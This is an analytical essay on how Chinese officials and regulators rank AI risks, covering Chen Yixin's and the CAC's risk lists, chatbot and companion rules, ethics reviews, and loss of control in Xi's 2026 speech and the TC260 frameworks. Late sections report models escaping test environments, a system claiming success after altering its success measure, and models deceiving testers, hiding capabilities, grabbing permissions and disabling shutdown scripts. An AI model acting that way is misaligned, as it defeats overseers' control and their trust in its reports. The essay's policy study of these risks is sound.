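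The fourth is foreign monopoly. Chen says countries that lead in AI use blacklists, export controls, industry standards and closed products to hold others back, and justify this as national security. Bloomberg's reporters thought this echoed Xi's July speech, in which he opposed stretching the idea of national security. Chen's complaint is a little inconsistent, since he stretches the idea himself to cover algorithmic bias.

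Bias comes under the fifth risk, a strain on "social governance", the official term for managing society. Opaque algorithms and tampered data may amplify existing prejudice, and misuse of personal information may destroy users' trust. It can be hard to say who is responsible for an automated decision, and the law keeps falling behind the technology.

The sixth risk is warfare. Chen points to the 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran, in which AI helped combine intelligence, identify targets and support decisions. He also counts shaping people's perceptions as a military use of AI, so propaganda appears in both the first risk and the last.

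Five of these six risks come from an enemy or a rival. Only the fifth would remain if China had neither.

### What Chen left out

The Chinese text of the six risks, carried by the financial website JRJ, doesn't mention unemployment or loss of control, and neither does the summary of the whole article in China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

It's surprising that Chen left out jobs. If security officials think AI could leave many graduates unemployed and angry, the paragraph on social governance was the natural place to say so, but he used it to discuss bias, privacy and legal responsibility. He may have left employment to the labour ministry, which was then preparing the October guidelines. He may also have thought the link between AI and unrest was too sensitive for a published article. But the article gives no evidence that the state security ministry already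 treats job losses from AI as a political threat.

Chen comes closest to discussing loss of control when he discusses automated decisions, where the problem is finding who is responsible, and AI agents that outsiders take over. He doesn't describe an AI system that acts against everyone's wishes.

His proposals reflect the same priorities. According to China Daily, he wants government departments to coordinate more closely, conduct stronger security reviews and build a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning. He also wants faster work on AI laws and more research into chips, software and the direction of AI development. A monitoring platform might catch an AI system that is out of control, but it would also be useful for finding automated accounts. The proposals would do little for workers displaced by AI, and they don't include asking companies to slow down.

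### The CAC's list of five risks

On September 1, twelve days before Chen's article came out, the CAC gave a different list. Wang Lihong, a deputy head of its Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, told a press conference that AI faced five main security risks, which CCTV News's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reported in full.

Wang began with the technology's built-in weaknesses: models are hard to explain, small changes to the input can produce wrong answers, and biased data can lead to discriminatory answers. Wang's second point was the jump in what models can do, which has made hacking easier and revealed a risk of "extreme loss of control". The third was the spread of agents like OpenClaw, which attackers can use for spying or as a way into a network.

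Her fourth risk was misuse, which she said included false and illegal information, easier access to dangerous biology, and falling demand for traditional labour. The fifth was "technological hegemony", by which she meant certain countries imposing export controls, publishing false test reports about other people's models, and using their advantage in training data to spread their values.

| Subject | Chen Yixin, September 13 | CAC, September 1 |
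|---|---|---|
| Rumour and propaganda | First | Part of the fourth; foreign "values infiltration" is in the fifth |
| Cyberattack | Second | Second and third |
| Espionage and leaks | Third | Part of the third |
| Foreign technological dominance | Fourth | Fifth |
| Bias and opaque algorithms | Part of the fifth | First |
| Warfare | Sixth | Absent |
| Loss of control | Absent | Second |
| Falling demand for labour | Absent | Part of the fourth |
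| Dangerous biology | Absent | Part of the fourth |

Wang cited recent incidents in which advanced models escaped their test environments during safety evaluations and attacked real systems belonging to outsiders. Chen wrote about the same sort of hacking ability, but as a weapon that foreign states could use. Wang shared that worry and also thought a model might do something nobody had asked it to do.

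Wang put employment under a heading about shocks to "social order and ethical boundaries". The placement is odd, since a company that replaces its translators with software isn't misusing AI in any ordinary sense. It suggests that at least some officials see a fall in demand for labour as a matter of social order, though employment came up only in the last clause of a long paragraph.

Wang put harmful content fourth, although the CAC is China's main internet censor. She works on cybersecurity and was speaking at the launch of a national cybersecurity week, so an official from the CAC's content departments might well have given a different list.

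A September 16 commentary in the *Guangming Daily*, a Party newspaper, similarly treated synthetic media first as a threat to ordinary readers' savings and then as a threat to public order. It discussed phishing emails and callers who imitate a relative's voice before warning that deepfakes can confuse the public, disturb online opinion and affect public order.

### Services that can sway or mobilise the public

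China's rules for AI companies address the political danger through a category of services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". The CAC and the Ministry of Public Security defined this category in a regulation of November 2018, before ChatGPT existed. It covers listed formats such as forums, microblogs, chat groups, short video and live streaming, as well as any other online service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or could get people to take part in a particular activity.

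"Public opinion attributes" concerns what people say to one another, and "social mobilisation capabilities" concerns what they might do together, such as join a protest or a boycott. A service falls under the rules if it has either one, and regulators don't have to show that it has ever caused trouble. In practice, they have treated almost any chatbot open to the Chinese public as covered.

The 2018 regulation requires a provider to assess the security of such a service before launching it, and again if new technology or a large rise in users changes the service's influence. Among other things, the provider must check that it verifies users' identities, keeps records of what they post and can help the police and state security agencies with investigations. It also needs technical measures against the "loss of control" (*shikong*) of the service's mobilising function. Chinese regulators were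 already using this phrase in 2018 to refer to crowds becoming uncontrollable.

The CAC later extended the category to AI through its rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022, and on synthetic media and generative AI in 2023. A company that wants to offer a new chatbot in China has to do roughly the following:

1. Before launch, it carries out the security assessment, which includes the bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and submits the results to the regulator.
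2. Within ten working days of starting the service, it files details of its algorithm, including what the algorithm is for and the company's own assessment of it. It then has to display its filing number.
3. Once the chatbot is running, it must stop any illegal output, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the problem. If users break the law with the service, it has to warn them, restrict them or cut them off.

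The 2023 measures exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore use a powerful biology model internally without this check, while a public chatbot that writes poems would probably have to undergo it.

Other rules apply more widely. Since September 2025, providers and platforms have had to label AI-generated content with visible marks for users and hidden ones that help trace a file's origin. Zou Xuegeng, a legal scholar who reviewed the rules in the *Guangming Daily* in September 2026, notes that an amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January of that year. It has a clause on AI and raises the maximum fine to 10 million yuan for network security failures with especially serious consequences.

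Some of the newest rules protect individuals and have little to do with the Party. On September 7, the Supreme People's Court told judges that creating and using a recognisable digital likeness of someone without consent violates that person's rights. Zou explains that an AI provider can also be liable if it doesn't act promptly on a complaint about defamatory output.

The public-opinion rules don't fit Chen's account of the threat very well. A foreign intelligence agency that wanted to flood Chinese social media with rumours would use its own model, and wouldn't file its algorithm with the CAC or label its videos. Labels and identity checks may help platforms spot such material, but testing a Chinese chatbot on forbidden subjects mainly affects what it tells ordinary Chinese users.

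So the rules seem to address a second fear, that a popular AI product could give people the wrong political ideas even with no enemy involved. Wang's remark about foreign values in training data expresses this fear. The *Guangming Daily* commentary describes the state's remedy, a public platform of approved Chinese-language text that supports the "correction" of large models' values.

### Does political order come first?

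Bloomberg's report puts hostile propaganda "at the top of Beijing's concerns", apparently because it comes first on Chen's list. The order of a list is weak evidence of priority. In November 2023 the same ministry published a list of AI's dangers that began with data theft, followed by cyberattack, economic security and military security, according to Akin Gump's *National Security Challenges Raised by Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The law firm's summary ends with "other risks" and doesn't name political security. If order measured priority, China's secret police would have had little interest in political security in 2023, which is hard to believe.

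Sceptics of the view that Chen puts political order first argue that he writes about security threats because he is a security minister. That explains which threats he lists, and probably why he leaves out employment. It doesn't explain their sequence, because catching spies is as much his ministry's job as protecting the Party.

Official doctrine better explains why Chen puts political security first. Xi's "holistic approach to national security", which Chen invokes in his first paragraph, has treated political security as the foundation of every other kind since 2014. It would be strange for a minister to put it third in a signed article. The doctrine is good evidence that Xi cares more about Party rule than about other forms of security. But a minister following it would put political security first on any subject, so we learn little about AI in particular from Chen's list.

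Chen's rank also limits what his article can prove. He is not in the Politburo, and Martin notes that his ministry reports to the Party's top political-legal body. More senior texts have a different emphasis. The readout of the Politburo's April 2025 session on AI, which was addressed to the Party itself, didn't name political order. Xinhua's commentary on the risk section of Xi's July 2026 speech covers biased algorithms, "information cocoons", privacy and keeping AI under human control, but not hostile forces or ideology.

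Xi was speaking to foreigners in July, though, and Chinese leaders can also raise the subject with them in terms of sovereignty. The second point of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, opposes using an advantage in AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' social systems and social order. It follows a general point about putting people first. This is essentially Chen's first risk, stated three years earlier and with far more authority. The official English text, 中国网信网's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), also calls on countries to put "equal emphasis on development and security", so it shows that Xi shares the concern but not that he ranks it first.

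Binding rules are stronger evidence of how China's leaders rank these risks than any list. By August 2023 a Chinese company needed a political check before it could offer a chatbot to the public. The government has not created a comparable check for models that could help someone make a weapon or that could escape their operators' control. Officials have had to assess effects on jobs only since October 2026, and only for some projects.

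Opponents can answer that the political rules came early because they were easy to write. The CAC already had a legal category, a staff of censors and years of practice with social media, and it could treat a chatbot as one more publisher. The problem was also immediate, since a chatbot in 2023 could embarrass the Party but couldn't escape anyone's control. Other governments have also regulated synthetic media. Zou points out that more than 30 American states have passed laws on deepfakes in elections and political communication, and that the European Union's transparency duties took effect in August 2026. Unlike China's rules, which protect a government that voters can't remove, those laws try to protect voters who can remove theirs.

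This reply explains why the political rules came first, but not why the leaders have kept them despite developers' complaints.

Still, the leaders seem to want less political control than they could get. Chen himself calls security a baseline and innovation the driving force. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which the standards committee TC260 drafted under the CAC's guidance, makes promoting innovation the first priority. On this view, as long as AI products don't threaten political order, the government is happy for companies to build and sell as much AI as they can.

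The condition has an important gap because Chinese companies release many of their best models as open weights. A user with some skill can remove the political filters from such a model and run it privately, without identity checks or logs. The modified model would be an excellent tool for producing the cheap, varied propaganda that Chen describes. Xi's continued support for open source would be hard to explain if political order always came first, unless the leaders are confident that their censors can catch what people produce with these models.

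## What leaders mean by AI ethics

Ethics is the only one of the four concerns named in Xi's 2018 letter and in both Politburo readouts on AI, but Xi has rarely explained what he means by it. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, his speech at the World AI Conference on July 17, 2026, Xi (2026) asked how governance could keep up when technology challenges ethics, but he didn't say which challenges he meant. Later in the speech he listed ethical principles alongside laws and policies as ways to make AI safe, reliable and controllable, so he seems to treat ethics mainly as a means of controlling AI.

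Officials use the word "ethics" in several ways. Sometimes they mean protecting people from harmful products, and sometimes treating workers fairly when software manages them. They also want AI to be "for good", which includes giving it approved values. Xi also uses moral language about fairness between countries, although in Shanghai he asked about ethics and the widening gap between countries in separate questions.

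### Protecting people from harmful products

Xi's fullest statement on AI ethics is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which he announced in October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The Initiative calls for the protection of personal privacy and opposes discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender in how developers collect data and design algorithms. It also calls on countries to "put ethics first" by writing ethical guidelines, setting up ethics reviews and making clear who is responsible for what.

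The Chinese phrase translated as "put ethics first", *lunli xianxing*, is closer to "ethics goes ahead". It means that governments should have ethical rules ready early, not that they should value ethics above growth. It is the eighth of eleven points.

China has since set up its own AI ethics reviews, similar to those for medical experiments. Ministries published a draft in August 2025, and Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) announced on April 3 that ten government departments had issued the final trial measures. According to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, universities, hospitals, research institutes and companies need an ethics committee if their AI work could threaten things like human dignity, health or public order. If they can't run one properly, they can hire an outside service centre.

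Before a project starts, the person in charge has to describe its algorithms, data and likely users, and submit a risk assessment and an emergency plan. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. It considers whether the project benefits people, whether it is biased, whether users can intervene in what the system does and whether the developers protect privacy. It also checks that the developers explain how the system works and keep records good enough to trace responsibility. It reviews approved projects at least once a year, and can suspend or stop them.

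Some projects also need a second review, by experts whom the government brings together. China Electronics News lists the three categories:

- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- systems that can mobilise the public or guide "social consciousness"
- highly autonomous decision-making systems used where safety or health is at risk

Developers may be able to skip the second review if their product already has to go through a registration process that covers ethics. Many public chatbots could qualify because they already have to register with the CAC.

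Under the new system, an AI company's own committee will usually decide whether its project is ethical. This makes the system less strict than the regulation of medicines, to which Geopolitechs compares it, because a drug company can't approve its own drug. The measures require the committee to be able to work independently, but its members may still hesitate to stop a product their employer has spent a year building. The measures also set no fines of their own and rely on penalties in other laws.

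The measures took effect immediately, but the system is still at an early stage. In May 2026 the industry ministry started a pilot programme in provinces and cities that host national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The programme's tasks include helping organisations set up committees and exploring how to build the service centres. The announcement named algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as growing ethical risks.

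### Companion chatbots

China's most detailed rules on AI ethics deal with emotional dependence. The CAC published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025 and issued the final version with four other departments in April 2026. The rules took effect on July 15, two days before Xi's speech in Shanghai. They cover services that imitate a human personality and offer the public continuing emotional interaction, such as a virtual girlfriend or a chatbot for lonely pensioners. Customer service bots, work assistants and educational tools are exempt.

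In 2025 a state-linked research centre surveyed more than 8,500 Chinese minors. Over 60% had used AI, and more than 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI, not real people, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). It isn't clear whether the 20% refers to all the children or only to those who had used AI, in which case it would be about one in eight of those surveyed.

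The table gives the main duties, as Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes them.

| Situation | What the company has to do |
|---|---|
| Any user | Make clear that the user is talking to AI; let the user leave easily; avoid emotional manipulation and designs meant to replace real relationships |
| Signs of dependence | Show pop-up reminders that the content comes from AI, and a reminder for every two hours of continuous use |
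| Signs of suicide, self-harm or major financial loss | Intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Users under 18 | Offer no virtual partners or relatives; provide a special mode with time limits and parental controls |
| Users under 14 | Get a guardian's consent for any other human-like service |
| Chat records | Let users copy and delete them; get separate consent before training models on sensitive personal information |
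| Before launch, and on reaching 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users | Carry out a safety assessment and send it to the provincial internet regulator |

One of these duties shows how Chinese ethical principles can become law. The science ministry's non-binding AI ethics norms of 2021 included a right to stop interacting with an AI system at any time. By 2026, binding rules barred companion apps from prolonging a conversation to stop a user from leaving.

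Authorities can fine a company that refuses to correct a violation up to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if the violation harms someone's life or health. A large company could easily pay that, so the authorities' power to shut down a service gives it a much stronger reason to comply.

Several companies acted before the deadline. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen were withdrawing user-created agents. Xinhua also names Tencent's chatbot, Yuanbao, among the platforms suspending their agent features. In February, *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) had warned that the draft could impose significant new burdens on makers of companions and chatbots. The companies may have decided that removing the agents was cheaper than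 checking each one.

The rules are modest evidence that growth does not outrank every risk. The State Council's AI Plus opinions of August 2025 called for faster development of companion apps, as the legal scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) point out in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, a study of the rules. Less than a year later, regulators accepted that some of those apps would shrink or disappear. But they gave up fairly little, because the rules exempt the uses of AI that matter most for productivity.

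### Workers managed by algorithms

The ethics-review measures direct committees to check whether developers have taken steps to prevent "algorithmic exploitation", but don't define the phrase. The obvious example is a delivery app that keeps shortening the time allowed for each trip until riders have to speed or run red lights to avoid a penalty.

Geopolitechs writes that ride-hailing and food delivery platforms now have to let humans override their algorithms, to prevent this sort of exploitation. The measures themselves are much vaguer. They don't mention drivers or riders, and refer instead to whether "users" can intervene in a system. With dispatch software, the user might be the platform's manager, who already has that power, rather than the rider who needs it.

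This concern about workers also seems to come more from ministries than from Xi, who did not mention workers in the 2023 Initiative or his July 2026 speech. The October 2026 employment guidelines told officials to curb the abuse of algorithms, but as a matter of labour rights, without using the language of ethics. That may be better for workers, because a rider can take a labour law claim to a tribunal but has no obvious way to appeal against an ethics committee's decision. The measures give a right of appeal only to the applicant, which in this case would be the company.

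### AI for good, and whose good

Chinese leaders often say that AI should be *xiangshang xiangshan*, which official translators render as "for the positive, for good". Xi used it repeatedly in Shanghai. The phrase could cover almost anything from diagnosing cancer to spreading approved political ideas, but his remarks there about AI's values help clarify what he means.

In the third of his four points, Xi said that AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations or the uniqueness of each country's culture. He wanted "humanity's common values" to shape AI's values, and hoped the technology would help civilisations understand one another. His audience included heads of state, government and international organisations, according to the Chinese Consulate General in Chicago's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026).

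The worry about culture is reasonable. If a model learns mostly from English-language text, a student in Jakarta who asks it about marriage or religion may get American assumptions in fluent Indonesian, even if nobody intended this. Even a government with no interest in censorship could want models that know more about its own languages and history. But Xi asked for little in practice. He proposed no test for cultural bias and didn't say who would decide whether a model had the right values.

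Xi's two requests sometimes conflict. Cultures disagree about the position of women and the limits of free speech, for example, so a model can't always respect every national tradition and also apply one set of common values. The 2023 Initiative listed those values as peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom. Xi didn't repeat the list in 2026, and doing so wouldn't have settled much, because the Party describes its own system as a democracy. Letting each government interpret the common values for itself would remove the conflict, but the values would then no longer restrain any government.

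Xi's wording supports that interpretation, because he spoke of the cultures of *countries*. A government could use this wording to demand that a foreign chatbot follow the official version of its history, but a minority group or a citizen who rejects that version would find it harder to use.

Inside China, regulators are more specific about AI's values. Companies that make companion chatbots must train them on data that complies with the law and with "core socialist values". A Chinese official may see no contradiction between this and Xi's appeal to humanity's common values, since the official list of socialist values also includes democracy, freedom, equality and justice.

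Xi may have meant his point about culture as his answer to the question about ethics. He asked four questions and then made four points. The second question and second point were both about security, and the fourth question and fourth point were both about sharing AI's benefits. The third question was about ethics, and the third point was about culture and values. If Xi intended the parallel, the ethical problem he most wanted to discuss with foreign leaders was the clash of cultures rather than privacy or children. But the order may be a coincidence, because the first question, about living with machines that think, doesn't match the first point, about open innovation.

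### Fairness between countries

In his fourth point, on global governance, Xi asked governments to work through the United Nations, coordinate their rules and technical standards, and help developing countries build AI capacity. He warned that the world could otherwise create a "new historical injustice". He didn't name the earlier injustice, but he was probably thinking of the industrial revolutions, which made some countries rich and powerful while others fell behind or lived under colonial rule.

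Xi directed the warning at two groups. He asked rich countries, above all the United States, to stop restricting access to AI. *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era* (Ma, 2026) places the speech in the context of export controls and corporate blacklists, and reports that observers saw it as a bid to lead global AI governance. Xi asked nothing difficult of developing countries and invited them to see China as the country that would help them catch up.

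He said that over five years China would provide 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, build AI application centres with six groups of countries, including the African Union and ASEAN, and help 30 countries use a Chinese system that gives early warning of dangerous weather. The weather system could save lives. The training offer is small, at 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world, or fewer than ten per country.

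Fairness between countries is also the ethical cause that requires the least sacrifice from China, because American export controls hurt Chinese companies and Xi would oppose them anyway. He may still be sincere, and a poor country benefits from a free Chinese model whatever Beijing's motives are. His commitment would be tested more if fairness required China to share something it would rather keep, such as the advanced models that officials were reportedly thinking of restricting.

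The 2023 Initiative made the same case in more detail. In it, China said that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, regardless of size, strength or "social system". China opposed technological monopolies, exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures", its usual term for American sanctions. The Initiative was also meant for governments. Within a week of Xi's announcement, China's UN ambassador asked the UN to circulate the Initiative as a General Assembly document (Zhang, 2023, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*).

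The main change between the two texts concerns individuals. The 2023 Initiative covered privacy, discrimination and the rights of "various groups". In his 2026 speech Xi mentioned none of these, and he gave cultural diversity, which the Initiative hadn't discussed, a point of its own. Addressing foreign leaders, he chose to talk about what countries owe one another. The omission doesn't show that he had stopped caring about privacy, since a speech has less room than an eleven-point programme, he referred to the Initiative with approval, and by 2026 his ministries were writing detailed rules.

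### A theorist's four headings

Party theorists try to organise Xi's scattered remarks into a system. Yang Xiujun (2024), a professor at Shanghai University's School of Marxism, made one such attempt in the journal *Marxism Studies*. Yang sorts Xi's statements on AI under four headings and gives each one a role:

| Heading | Its role in Yang's scheme |
|---|---|
| Strategic opportunity | Foundation |
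| Technological empowerment | Core |
| Ethical norms | Safeguard |
| People's livelihood | Ultimate purpose |

Yang makes livelihood the purpose of the whole system, so the order of the roles, with growth first and ethics third, shouldn't be read as an official ranking. The scheme does suggest that ethics protects AI development and isn't a goal in its own right, which fits the way Xi spoke about ethical principles in Shanghai.

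The four-part scheme is also Yang's, not Xi's. Xi didn't group his remarks this way in the speeches Yang quotes, and two years later Chen Yixin found eight aspects. If a fixed official list existed, a minister and a professor writing for Party audiences would probably both have used it. Yang's article is good evidence of what a theorist could safely say in 2024, but weak evidence of Xi's priorities.

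Yang's choice of quotations is more informative, because Yang looked for Xi's statements about ethics and found mainly statements about security. The section on ethical norms relies mostly on the Politburo's 2018 study session, including Xi's request for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable. It adds a 2021 Politburo meeting on improving governance in biological, cyber, data and AI security. The section on livelihood is about using AI to improve work, daily life and public services, and doesn't discuss people who lose their jobs to it.

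The scholars Yao and Qiu treat employment, social governance and ethics as three separate challenges in *The Development and Application of AI Technology* (2025), whereas the CAC's Wang Lihong grouped falling demand for labour with ethics.

### Is ethics another name for ideological control?

Sceptics can find plenty of support in these texts. In introducing its translation of the draft ethics-review rules, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, CSET writes that committees must confirm that AI doesn't endanger lives or undermine the "Communist Party-led social order". That is CSET's interpretation, and the final measures use the milder phrase "public order". But the interpretation is plausible, since the short list of projects that need a second review includes systems that can sway public opinion. Few people outside China would call that ability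 an ethical risk in the same sense as a danger to someone's health.

Yang is more open about the connection, warning in the same article that weak ethical rules could lead to problems with privacy and "ideological security", and that algorithms may help to spread historical nihilism, neoliberalism and populism. Historical nihilism is the Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own. The companion rules also ban it, in a list of forbidden content that begins with threats to national security and incitement to subversion. The rules are best known for protecting children, but they would also forbid a chatbot from comforting a grieving user by agreeing with her about a forbidden episode in Chinese history.

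The political bans don't seem to explain why regulators wrote the companion rules, because the 2023 measures on generative AI already banned subversive content and still apply to companion apps. If the CAC had only wanted censorship, it could have enforced those measures instead of writing new rules. The 2026 rules mostly add provisions on dependence, manipulation, children, older people and users in crisis.

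Regulators elsewhere worry about the same harms. People can want a chatbot to respond properly when a teenager talks about suicide without caring about the Party's ideology. Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* describes China as the latest of several jurisdictions to act on these harms. New York and California already have laws on companion chatbots. *我们还是理性人吗？* ("Are we still rational?", 2026), a report by Xin Yanyan and colleagues at Fudan University, discusses suicides of young users in the United States and the lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI.

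But the Chinese approach differs from the American one. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin Yanyan, 2026), an article on embedding values and procedural safeguards, compares the two using the draft version of China's rules. On Xin's account, American laws mostly let adults decide what relationship they want with a machine, and intervene in extreme cases such as self-harm. China's regulators assume that users are vulnerable, and want designers to build social values into the product. This gives more protection to someone who is slowly withdrawing from friends and family but is never in immediate danger, and it gives the state more say over what a healthy relationship looks like.

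The sceptics are largely right about approved values, where "ethics" often means ideology, and partly right about ethics review. They are mostly wrong about dependence and the protection of children. A harder problem is that some of the same tools can be used both to protect users and to enforce political control. To notice that a user is in danger, a company has to monitor private conversations for signs of distress and know whom to contact. The rules bar it from sharing those conversations without consent unless the law provides otherwise, and Chinese law gives the police and state security agencies broad powers to demand data.

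## Has loss of control become a concern of the top leadership?

The best evidence that China's top leaders worry about losing control of AI is Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026. Other leaders had given vaguer signals, such as Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's talk of a Pandora's Box at Davos and Premier Li Qiang's call in 2025 to weigh development against security. Xi had warned a Politburo study session in January 2026 about technology getting out of control, but he was discussing future industries in general, whereas the Shanghai speech was about AI.

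### What Xi said in Shanghai

Xi began with the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, where young scholars first proposed the idea of AI, and compared the technology to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. He then asked his four questions about living with AI and advised other governments to develop it openly, keep it under control, respect cultural differences, and work through the United Nations so that poorer countries benefit too. After that he described China's record, promised help to developing countries, and returned to the dangers of AI near the end.

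Xi's second piece of advice was about risk. He wanted AI to be "a trusted tool for humanity" and asked governments to take its "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. He said they should build up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent abuse and keep AI "always under human control". As part of the same advice, he objected to countries that overstretch the idea of national security or put their own security above that of others.

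Most of these measures were familiar from the Politburo's AI session of April 2025. "Under human control" is narrower than "safe, reliable and controllable", the formula Xi used then, because an AI system wouldn't meet it just by running on Chinese chips. The new phrase still leaves open which humans would have control.

"Inherent" and "secondary" are terms used by Chinese regulators. An inherent risk (*neisheng*), such as a model making things up, comes from the technology itself. A secondary risk (*yansheng*) comes from AI's wider effects on society, and regulators put AI's escape from human control in this category. Most of the foreign leaders in the hall probably missed the significance of these terms, but a Chinese official who works on AI would have recognised them. Rebecca Arcesati, in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, thought the mention of inherent risks might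 show that Xi was worried about safety flaws in the design of models.

Xi mentioned loss of control by name but did not discuss employment. He said that earlier technological revolutions had reshaped "our way of work and life", then went straight on to the economic leap that followed. The word "work" is partly the translator's, since Xinhua's Chinese text has "ways of production and life". Regulators count harm to employment as a secondary risk, so Xi may have included jobs without naming them.

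### The Chinese and English texts

The official English version of the speech differs from the Chinese in ways that affect how worried Xi seems.

| Chinese text, translated literally | Official English text |
|---|---|
| China has always given equal weight to development and security | "China lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development" |
| AI that is safe, reliable and controllable | AI that is "safe, secure and controllable" |
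| The faster AI advances, the more precisely we must judge how far regulation should go | "We must make its oversight and governance precise and effective" |
| The faster AI advances, the more promptly we must improve measures to guard against loss of control | "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" |

The first difference makes Xi sound more safety-minded in English. In Chinese he repeated the familiar slogan that pairs development with security. The translators dropped the pairing, so someone reading only the English could conclude that safety had become a higher priority.

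The Chinese wording on loss of control is stronger than the English. "Constantly" suggests routine maintenance, while *jishi*, "promptly" or "in time", implies that the measures could come too late. Xi also tied the need for them to the speed of the technology, so by his reasoning governments should take precautions faster if AI advances faster.

Xi wanted faster precautions, but in the same sentence he asked governments to judge the *chidu*, or proper degree, of regulation. An official would normally understand this as a warning against regulating too much as well as too little.

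The Chinese phrase for guarding against loss of control, *fangfan shikong*, doesn't specify who might lose control of what. China's internet regulators used *shikong* about crowds in 2018. The subject of Xi's sentence is AI technology, so the natural reading is that people might lose control of AI. Loss of control was the only specific danger he named in that closing passage, though he had mentioned malicious use and the gap between rich and poor countries earlier in the speech.

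### How the idea rose from the regulators

The idea of AI escaping human control had already appeared in *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), which the standards committee TC260 released on September 9 of that year under the CAC's guidance. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the committee wrote that it could not rule out a future AI obtaining outside resources by itself, replicating itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, and that such an AI might then compete with humans for control.

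In this scenario, a system that obtains computing power can run copies of itself, which makes it harder to switch off because every copy has to be found. But the committee's wording, "could not rule out", is cautious, and it was describing a distant possibility.

TC260 published version 2.0 of its framework on September 15, 2025. It kept the structure of the first version but classified risks more finely and introduced principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The committee also changed the loss-of-control scenario, so that AI might now make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence before acquiring resources and seeking power.

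Regulators can watch AI and write rules as they go if it becomes dangerous gradually, but after a sudden leap they could probably rely only on measures they had already prepared. That may be why version 2.0 also proposed circuit breakers and one-click control.

Version 2.0 also added the governance principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to an expert interpretation on the CAC's website, the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, including the possibility of AI "breaking loose". Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance, China Daily reports. But in his commentary on the CAC's website, Wang said the framework protected humanity's long-term survival along with national security and social stability, two of the state's usual concerns.

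Version 3.0 came out on September 14, 2026, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week. The CAC's data and technology centre helped draft it, along with research institutes and companies, according to the regulator's announcement, 网信中国's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

In the preface, TC260 warns that AI has begun to speed up its own progress through recursive self-improvement, in which each AI helps build a better one and people do less of the work each time. The committee says the technology's pace and direction might go beyond what humans can foresee and control, and calls for vigilance.

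Ma Xingjun, a researcher at Fudan University, has seen a small version of the problem in his work on self-improving AI. He told The Paper, a Shanghai news site, in September 2026 that a system sometimes reported that it had finished a task when it had actually changed the measure of success. If a system like that were designing its successor, its developers might approve one version after another because the scores kept going up.

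Version 3.0 also covers the behaviour of existing models. TC260 writes that a model pursuing a goal may take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive the people testing it, hide what it can do, or refuse instructions. The committee's examples include models that altered or disabled the script meant to shut them down. American and Chinese models escaped from their test environments during 2026, so the committee could treat part of the risk as a present problem, whereas two years earlier it had only declined to rule the risk out.

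Much of the new material is about AI agents, and the committee gave them a separate risk-management appendix. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that agents get this emphasis because what they do in the virtual world can now affect the physical one. Until recently, he said, people mostly moved information from the physical world into the virtual one.

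The drafters also want research into principles that countries could agree on for dealing with catastrophic risks. They don't say what the principles should be.

All three versions are voluntary. DataGuidance's *Overview of AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* notes that the first was neither a law nor a national standard. The interviewer on state television described version 3.0 as guidance. Wen replied that regulators could still use it as a ruler to measure companies, and that a company that followed it would earn its customers' trust. Ignoring the framework is not itself illegal, but a Chinese developer that does so might face a more difficult inspection.

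The wording of these documents suggests that the regulators influenced Xi. The Chinese name of the 2025 principle includes the words *fangfan shikong*, and Xi used the same words ten months later. The official English translations obscure the connection because they render *fangfan* as "preventing" in the framework and "forestall" in the speech. In September 2026 TC260 then copied Xi's sentence on monitoring, emergency response and human control into the principle almost word for word.

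The second step is much less informative than the first. Chinese officials are supposed to repeat what Xi says, so TC260 would probably have copied his sentence whether or not it agreed with him. Xi was under no such pressure to use a standards committee's vocabulary. His speechwriters may have taken the phrase from a ministry's draft without much thought, but he had already used similar language to the Politburo in January, which makes that less likely.

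### Beijing's reaction to American warnings

On September 12, 2026, two days before version 3.0 came out, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay arguing that leading laboratories must slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed it. Amodei wanted a "worldwide pacing of the frontier", which he said would need China's cooperation. But he also wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible over autocracies, and the United States to continue restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

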